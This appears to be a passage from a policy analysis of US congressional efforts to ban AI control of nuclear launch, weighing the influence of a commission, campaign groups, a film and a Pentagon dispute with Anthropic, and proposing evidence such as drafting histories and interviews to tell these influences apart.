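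The proposals that got through did so because they required little change from the military. The committee accepted a ban on something the military does not plan to do and left out a ban on something it may already be doing. It also kept the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", instead of adopting a stricter standard. A launch ban would have required just as little change in 2023, but no committee acted on it until the dispute provided an occasion.

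The commission was probably the most important influence before 2025. The Biden administration did roughly what it had recommended, and the sponsors of the 2023 bill quoted it. But the commission had described human control as existing policy, so the administration might have made the same promises anyway.

The campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the 2023 bill and harder to see in each later text. The phrase "meaningful human control" is missing from section 1638, from the Coons-Reed bill and from what Liang reports of the committee's draft. This does not prove that the campaigners failed. Groups such as Council for a Livable World helped to publicise the 2023 bill, and without it the senators of 2026 might not have thought of adding nuclear launch to their lists. Campaigners often keep a proposal available until events make it useful. But the senators might also have thought of nuclear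 launch on their own, because it is the first example most people would give if asked what AI should never control.

Officials would probably have made the promises of 2022 and 2024 even if nobody had campaigned on AI in nuclear command since 2021, because they had their own reasons to. The clause in the Senate committee's draft is harder to judge. It might well have appeared anyway, but without an earlier bill to copy, it might have been vaguer or come later. No public document connects *Artificial Escalation* with any bill, law or diplomatic statement.

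### Evidence that would separate them

The drafting history would be the most useful evidence. Congressional staff keep successive versions of a bill, and lawyers in the Senate's drafting office prepare the formal text from a member's instructions. If the nuclear clause was in a draft from before January 2026, the Anthropic dispute cannot have been its origin. A memo from a campaign group to the office with the same unusual wording would be strong evidence of the group's influence. These papers are normally confidential, but former staff sometimes describe them in interviews or leave them to archives.

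Interviews could help sooner if researchers asked open questions. An aide who is asked whether *Artificial Escalation* mattered may say yes to be polite. Researchers would learn more by asking where the clause came from and seeing whether the aide mentions the film, a briefing, the 2023 bill or Anthropic without prompting. They could also compare senators whose staff attended the Federation of American Scientists' meetings with similar senators whose staff did not, although offices that attend are probably more interested to begin with. A randomised design like the Schiffs' experiment would avoid that problem, but organisers would have to invite offices at random.

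Britain and France have made the same promise about human control as the United States, but neither has had a public fight with an AI company on the scale of the Anthropic dispute. If their parliaments also begin to write the promise into law, that dispute will look less important as a cause of legislation.

The final text of the defence act will also offer evidence of negotiators' motives. If they keep the nuclear ban but drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the most likely reason is that they had to give up little to keep the ban. If they keep all three, concern about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was probably strong enough to overcome some resistance. If they drop all three, their motives will be hardest to interpret, because they may have objected to the nuclear ban or just preferred the House's shorter AI provisions.
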